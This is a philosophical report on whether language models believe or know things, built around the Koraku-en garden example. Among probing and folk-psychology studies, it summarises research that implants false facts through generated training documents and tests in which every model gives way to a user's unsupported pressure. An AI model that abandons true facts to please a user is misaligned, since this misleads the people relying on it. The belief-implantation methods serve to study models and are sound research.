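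Critics have objected that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things it writes about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a highly intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that when one islander describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus will not understand, because it has never encountered anything the words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they reply that an able enough one could form hypotheses about what kind of world produces such messages, and that text about cats is caused by cats. Text about a garden is likewise caused by the garden. Most people who know where Koraku-en is have never been there and learned it from somebody else's words, so the lack of direct contact cannot by itself stop a model from knowing it.

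Another objection is that models are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Millière and Buckner say this objection commits the "redescription fallacy" because it treats what a system was trained to do as a full description of what it does.

But the training objective still matters, because a state that represents something must be capable of being wrong about it. If a state's only function is to predict text, "Tokyo" is the correct output whenever the writer thinks the garden is there. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that later training can give a state the function of tracking the world, because people who rate a model's answers reward factual accuracy. If they are right, a chatbot could hold a false belief about Koraku-en, but it is doubtful whether the model it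 was built from could.

The last objection Goldstein and Levinstein consider is that models merely memorise. They point to a small network that first memorised sums in modular arithmetic and then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, learned a general method. The Othello model also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible openings when that opening was left out of its training data. The objection doesn't matter for Koraku-en, since people also have to memorise where a garden is and can't work it out from general principles.

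### Acting on what is stored

Goldstein and Levinstein think a belief must help guide its owner's actions, so representation alone is not enough. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Robert Stalnaker, whom they quote, says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A model that believes Koraku-en is in Okayama and has the goal of getting a visitor to Koraku-en should therefore buy a ticket to Okayama.

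Agents built on language models now do things of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into steps, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. They see three complications:

- Users set the agents' goals.
- Each session starts without memories of earlier ones.
- Current training methods may produce shallow habits that depend on the wording of the prompt.

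The first doesn't seem to count against belief. If an employee buys a train ticket because her boss asked her to, she still believes that the train goes to Okayama. The second matters less for facts like this one, which a model stores in its weights (the settings fixed in training) and can therefore use in every session.

The third is a version of the threat Goldstein and Levinstein consider most serious, that small changes in wording can change what a model does. One reply they suggest is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. The second reply would explain any inconsistency unless researchers could find out what a model believes without asking it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world, but leave open whether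 they have beliefs.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner also describe, argue that language models have beliefs and intentions. They say people can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, and by the same standard language models answer questions. In their view, answering makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so the models must have those too. But answering a question may not require believing the answer. Radford's quiz-taker also answered questions, and philosophers dispute whether he believed his answers. An answer supports thin belief at most, and only once a guess has been ruled out.

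### Four standards for belief inside a model

Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but this method doesn't work for a language model because it gains nothing from winning. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They set four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

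Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should have learned, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Coherence requires the state's verdicts to be consistent. If it marks "Koraku-en is in Okayama" as true, it should also mark "Okayama is the city where Koraku-en is" as true and the negation as false. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work for every subject, from gardens to numbers. The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output.

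These are standards for belief, not knowledge. A state could meet all four and still be wrong about Koraku-en, or right by luck. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, which would have brought the standards closer to justification, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test.

Early probes did badly. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Another team looked for a coherent state without using truth labels, and its method proved fragile too. Many properties go together with truth in any convenient set of examples. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" is true, but it is also easy to check online and accepted by most people who have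 heard of the garden, and a probe might be detecting either of those properties instead. These failures show only that the probes were poor instruments, so they are not evidence for or against belief.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, turns a question into an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model answers some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese. A model that worked this way could combine the garden's city with the city's region to say which part of Japan the garden is in. Combining facts like this is good evidence for thin belief, because the model uses a stored fact to answer questions about something else. It would also be evidence for knowledge if the model had acquired the fact in the right way, but tracing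 the model's steps cannot show how it acquired the fact.

Geonhee Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in the errors models make. Models can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion, but what they have learned about the world can override the logic when it conflicts with the conclusion. People make the same mistake when they reject a valid argument because they disbelieve its conclusion. The finding supports crediting models with belief, since they rely on what they have learned even when the task is to set it aside. It doesn't support crediting them with knowledge in particular, because a stored falsehood could interfere in the same way.

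Researchers have also begun to train language models, known as activation oracles, to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. But an oracle that reports that the garden is in Okayama might be drawing on its own training rather than the other model's activations. A fairer test would use something that only the model under study has learned, such as a falsehood researchers taught it.

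### Implanted facts

Researchers implant a falsehood in a language model by training it further on many documents, written by another model, that treat the falsehood as true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so these experiments can provide evidence of belief but not of knowledge.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines what makes the method work. The researchers began with poor documents. These contradicted the invented story in places, stated the false claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of their origin, such as "[Name Here]". The researchers then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the story and state the claim directly did much more to implant the claim than making them realistic. The apparent credibility of the sources also mattered little, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests.

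If a model would have learned that Koraku-en is in Nagoya just as readily from consistent documents of no authority, then it did not learn that the garden is in Okayama by weighing its sources. Philosophers who think justification requires weighing sources will deny that the model knows where the garden is. Others hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and they can reply that most of what people write about the location of gardens is accurate. On their view, the model knows where Koraku-en is, but only because its training text was accurate. If a researcher invented a claim about an obscure garden, trained a model on it, and later discovered that the claim was true, the model would have a true belief but not knowledge, much like the woman whose banana someone takes out of the box and puts back.

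How the false claim reaches the model also matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as true, using 200 to 500 documents per claim. For comparison, the researchers trained 25 other models, each on 10,000 documents for a single claim, with nothing in the prompt. The new method worked better than putting the claim in the prompt of a model without this training. But when a user argued back over several turns, the model held on to the claim less firmly than the models trained on documents alone.

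The models therefore seem to differ in how far they accept a claim and how far they merely act as if it were true, a difference that talk of belief is meant to capture. But resistance to argument is an imperfect measure of it. A model may give up the claim that Koraku-en is in Nagoya because it still has "Okayama" stored from its original training, in which case doing so is a sign that it has another belief, rather than none.

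### Facts under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged models on facts they had learned in the ordinary way. They define a core belief as one that so many others depend on that people protect it even when they cannot answer an argument against it. Their five candidates were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth is round, that evolution is true, that the moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

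Each conversation began with the user making a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the model correcting him. He then challenged the correction without offering any evidence about Spain. He might say that friends should trust each other, or that the model was only repeating training data it could not check. If the model conceded that it had no real knowledge, he used the concession against it, and if it tactfully sidestepped the challenge, he accused it of evasion.

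Every model gave way at some point. Appeals to friendship were enough to sway the earlier models, typically within three to eight turns. Some later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected those appeals and gave way only after philosophical arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these facts as core beliefs under the conditions tested.

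A model counted as having given way if, in even one of five runs, it agreed that Barcelona is the capital or suspended judgement. Sokol and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred, and they tested no people. They note that no model that gave way kept its claim while admitting it could not answer the argument, but this is true almost by definition, since a model that did so would not have given way.

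The results count against thick belief, which involves open endorsement and commitment, but not against thin belief. A philosophy student may admit in a seminar that she cannot know whether she has hands and then pick up her bag. Similarly, a model that has conceded that Barcelona is the capital of Spain still has the same weights, and in a new conversation it starts by correcting the user again. Whether it knows that Madrid is the capital depends on the account of knowledge. If knowing is a capacity to get something right, as Ryle thought, the model can have the capacity and fail to use it under pressure, like Kate in her exam. If knowing requires confidence that survives empty arguments, the model does not know, though many people might not either.

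The experiment also lacks a comparison with facts on which little else depends. If models protect some beliefs more than others, they should abandon a belief about where the Koraku-en garden is sooner than the belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol and colleagues accept that their results leave this open, and running the same script on the garden's location would be a simple way to test it.

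## Whether the asymmetry carries over to machines

Since people seem to attribute knowledge more readily than belief, they might do the same with machines, and say that a language model knows that the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama while leaving open whether it believes anything. "Knows" can even sound more cautious than "believes". People readily say that a phone knows where it is, but rarely that it has beliefs about its location.

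Most of the relevant premises come from philosophers and psychologists writing about apes, children and exam candidates. The steps from those premises to conclusions about machines are this report's reconstructions, except where an author is named.

### Whether "knows" is the safer word

Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is simpler than attributing belief. Their evidence concerns how people and animals represent one another. Someone could add that when we can't tell what is going on inside a machine, we should use the simplest description that fits its behaviour, and conclude that we may credit the machine with knowledge and withhold belief. Neither the added premise nor the conclusion comes from Phillips and colleagues.

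This argument confuses a description that is easy to arrive at with one that claims little. Children learn to call something a dog before they learn to call it a mammal, but "it is a dog" says more than "it is a mammal". Likewise, saying that a model knows where the garden is implies that its answer is true, and not true by luck. Saying that it believes the answer implies neither. If whoever knows something also believes it, then for any model M and proposition p:

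P(M knows p) ≤ P(M believes p)

A cautious person who accepts the entailment thesis should therefore be at least as ready to credit the model with belief as with knowledge.

Gerken's warning about water and hydrogen applies here too. He thinks mental shortcuts make knowledge easy to attribute, but these shortcuts suit animals better than machines. A chimpanzee that watches fruit go behind a bag will usually remember it a minute later, so an observer can safely infer "she knows it" from "she saw it". But a language model may be unable to produce a fact that was in its training data, or may produce it only when the question is worded a certain way.

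Someone could fall back on crediting machines with a less demanding state, such as the awareness relation that some psychologists think monkeys attribute to others. This is the more modest claim that a machine has had access to some fact. But access alone does not seem to be enough for knowledge, since few people would say that a backup drive knows the many facts it has had access to.

### If people can know without believing

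A different argument starts from cases in which a person seems to know something without believing it. Murray and colleagues explain these cases by proposing that belief requires mental assent and knowledge does not. On this account, a machine that can store and use information but cannot assent to anything might know many things without believing any of them.

The usual reply is that at most thick belief is missing, and Buckwalter and colleagues extend this reply to computers in a footnote. They grant that it may sound odd to say a computer "believes" the information it represents, but find it much less odd to say it "on some level thinks" so. A model that has stored as true that the garden is in Okayama has a thin belief. Without that stored information it lacks the thin belief, but then it is hard to see how it could know where the garden is.

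Rose and Schaffer's dispositional belief leaves a little more room for the argument, because it requires that the stored information be available for endorsement. Kate, the panicking examinee, can endorse the date once she calms down, but it is less clear that a model can do anything that counts as endorsing what its weights store. So a machine might have the information without dispositionally believing it. But a notion of belief that requires endorsement is already fairly thick.

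The argument works best without appealing to feelings of conviction. Suppose a chatbot names Madrid as the capital of Spain but gives way when a user insists otherwise. On the account that Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take from Ryle, the chatbot might know the answer without clearly believing it, because it can get the answer right but has no steady tendency to stand by it. It may still have the thin belief, even when it gives way.

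Many definitions of knowledge rule out knowledge without belief, including four of the five that Fierro and colleagues adapt for language models. Even the least demanding of these, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, defines knowledge as true belief. Sartwell excludes lucky guesses because he thinks a guess is not a belief.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that uses the entailment thesis in the opposite direction, but calls it too simple to be persuasive. The argument is that language models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something entails believing it, so they have beliefs. But a model may answer correctly because the information is somewhere in its internal states, even if those states don't amount to knowledge.

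That objection damages the argument for knowledge without belief just as much, because both arguments assume that the machine knows something. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that in the simplest case, a bare language model, the machine doesn't "really" know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Some of those sequences are true statements, but only the people who use the model or supplied its training data can see that they have any special relation to truth.

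Shanahan has since explained, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that he did not mean to reduce every system to its bare model. He considers a series of systems built around language models, and thinks that talk of belief needs fewer caveats as the systems become more sophisticated. This gives little help to someone who wants to credit machines with knowledge before belief, because Shanahan thinks the bare model lacks a relation to truth, which knowledge needs at least as much as belief does.

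### An agent with an outdated file

Machines also make mistakes, which "knows" cannot describe. Suppose an AI agent manages supplies at a clinic with three fridges. The agent's file lists a vaccine in fridge A and the other two fridges as empty. A technician moves the vaccine to fridge B and forgets to update the file. A nurse then asks the agent to send a porter for a box of the vaccine. This case has the same structure as the Sally task, with the file in place of what Sally saw.

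| How an observer describes the agent | Where it should send the porter | Whether it should check first |
|---|---|---|
| It knows where the vaccine is | Fridge B | No |
| It does not know where the vaccine is | No definite prediction | Perhaps, if it can tell that it does not know |
| It falsely believes that the vaccine is in fridge A | Fridge A | No |

A competent agent with no sign that the file is out of date will probably send the porter to fridge A. An observer who says that the agent knows where the vaccine is will predict the wrong fridge. Saying that it does not know is true but too vague to predict which fridge it will choose. Only an observer who attributes a false belief to the agent can predict both which fridge it will choose and that it will not hesitate.

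We can explain why the agent goes to fridge A without saying that it has a belief. The agent knows what the file lists, and it follows the rule of fetching things from wherever the file lists them. Critics give similar behaviour-rule explanations for apes, and the explanation works for this one errand.

It does less well when the agent has to combine the file with other information. If an electrician emails that fridge A will lose power at noon, the agent should arrange to keep the vaccine cold, although neither the file nor the email mentions this. If a cleaner asks which fridge she can unplug, the agent may well suggest fridge B, which actually holds the vaccine. A critic could add a rule for each case, or say more briefly that the agent acts as it normally would if it knew that the vaccine was in fridge A. But on Ninan's proposal, to say that is to attribute a belief.

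The general argument, that describing a machine's errors requires attributing more than knowledge to it, is a reconstruction, but it follows the reasoning that led Dennett and others to propose false-belief tests for chimpanzees. Goldstein and Levinstein note a related difficulty for theories of representation. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that the vaccine is in fridge A only if, given that state and certain background conditions, the vaccine is certain to be there. No state of the agent carries that information on Tuesday. Dretske allows for error by considering what information the state carried while the subject was learning to use it.

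An agent can consistently say something false without having a false belief, though. If the nurse asks it to write a training exercise in which the vaccine is in fridge A, the agent makes no mistake by writing that. *Are language models rational?* explains the difference by the standard that a belief has to meet. If someone wrongly believes that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, her belief is defective simply because it is false. The agent's error counts as a false belief only if the state behind it is supposed to match where the vaccine is.

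The example also doesn't show that the agent needs beliefs in any rich sense. Thin belief is enough, and so is a registration, the simpler state that some psychologists think apes track. What the philosopher L.A. Paul calls an instrumental belief, a state that guides a system in successfully using an instrument for a defined task, may also be enough. To tell a belief from a registration, the clinic could list the same vaccine under two names, with an old entry putting it in fridge A under one name and a newer delivery note putting it in fridge B under the other. An agent that takes these for two vaccines should send the porter to a different fridge depending on which name the nurse uses. An observer who tracks only where the agent last had a record of each object would expect the agent to choose fridge B both times.

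The nearest real experiments give models false claims through training or in the prompt. Researchers discuss how deeply a model believes such a claim, as in the full title of *Believe It or Not*, and the clinic example shows why a word like "believes" is hard to avoid. How the model got the false claim may matter too. The models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* held claims from the prompt less firmly than claims from training, so an agent that has only read the clinic's file might change its mind if the porter objects, even if he has not looked in any fridge.

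### Consulting a machine and predicting it

Phillips and colleagues think that people attribute knowledge largely to find others to learn from. For machines, this suggests that the right description depends on the observer's purpose. A tourist who asks a chatbot where Koraku-en is may only need to consider whether it knows. The clinic's manager has to predict what an agent will do with bad information, so she needs to attribute belief, or something like it, to the agent.

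This argument is more modest than the others because it supports only a way of talking for a purpose, not the conclusion that any machine has knowledge but lacks belief. But someone using a machine as a source may have to consider what it takes to be true as well as what it knows. A clock that is always five minutes fast is never right, but anyone aware of the error can tell the time by it. Similarly, a model whose training data ends in spring may name the wrong prime minister after an autumn election. A user who expects this can still use the model as a source by discounting that answer or giving the model the news.

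Something can also be useful to consult without being a knower. People consult thermometers, and a thermometer's reading can be more useful than a witness's opinion. Similarly, being able to predict something's behavior by attributing beliefs to it doesn't show that it has them, as Davidson's example of the heat-seeking missile illustrates. The manager's predictions may be right even if the agent has no beliefs in the sense that matters to a philosopher.

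### What people say about robots and chatbots

Researchers studying how people describe machines have mostly asked about knowledge. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 513 people who had read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as a human employee, a company or a robot. On average, people attributed knowledge of the pollution to the robot about as strongly as to the human or the company.

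To find out whether participants meant literally that a robot knew something, Stuart and Kneer had them rate four statements: that Jarvis knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. People who credit a robot with knowledge only as a figure of speech should prefer the quotation marks or the talk of information when Jarvis is a robot. Participants showed no such preference. But the story had stated "Jarvis knows this", so they could agree by repeating what they had just read. They also rated each statement separately rather than choosing between them.

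One result suggests that people judge a machine's knowledge by more than what it could have known. When people in the story fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the human's (p = 0.027), but when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, the ratings did not differ. The weather cannot change what the agent knew when spreading the fertiliser. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a disaster people look for a human to hold responsible. The difference may also be due to chance, because the overall analysis found no significant interaction between the kind of agent and the outcome.

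The same researchers then varied the robot's abilities in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021). They told 347 people that the robot, Jarvis, was aware of a 20% risk of pollution. The simplest version had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A more advanced version had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. A third also had something like emotions. People were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and their answers about the other two did not differ.

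Kneer and Stuart conclude that people will blame a machine for recklessness only if it has theory of mind. The experiment doesn't establish that people think a knower must understand other minds, an idea Davidson might have welcomed, because the robot gained its theory of mind and its concept of human health at the same step. A robot without a concept of health can hardly know that it is endangering someone's health.

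Neither experiment asked whether Jarvis *believed* anything. The closest evidence comes from *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), a study with 333 participants. Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either a human or a robot, thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is out. In one version she has just left, so what Ken says is true and his belief is false. Here 75% of participants said the human Ken lied and 64% said the robot Ken did, but the difference was not statistically significant. To call this a lie, people presumably have to treat Ken as falsely believing that she is in, though again the story had told them what he thought.

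Kneer also cites Jaime Banks, who found that people treat robots much like humans in theory-of-mind tests, including a false-belief test, but are unwilling to say outright that robots have minds. So there is no clear sign that people attribute knowledge but not belief to machines.

More recent studies examine chatbots, but in broader terms. *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, reports from eleven experiments that people frequently attribute agency and experience to AI. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) separate experience, such as emotion, from intelligence, such as reasoning, to see how each relates to trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched either one of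 three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people thought the models had.

None of these studies set out to compare knowledge with belief. A study that did could use the clinic story, as long as it left out the words "knows" and "thinks". Researchers could vary whether the supply manager is a human or an AI and whether the manager's file is accurate or outdated. If the asymmetry carries over, people should say that a correctly informed AI knows where the vaccine is about as often as they say it of a human, but hesitate to say that a misinformed AI believes the vaccine is in fridge A.

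Even a clear result would mainly be evidence about people. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) considers a definition on which attributing a state to a robot means believing that the robot is in that state, and such beliefs can be false. The companion video changed what people attributed to language models without changing any model. Gerken adds that researchers largely agree on the right answer in a false-belief task, but tasks about knowledge often have no agreed answer to check people's responses against. That problem is worse for machines, because whether they know anything is itself disputed.

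Such studies can still be evidence about what "know" means. If ordinary speakers apply the word literally to robots, it is harder to claim that its meaning rules out machine knowledge. The attributions also have practical consequences, whether or not they are true. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, participants judged the farming company less reckless when its robot was more sophisticated, so a firm could benefit from persuading the public that its machines know what they are doing.
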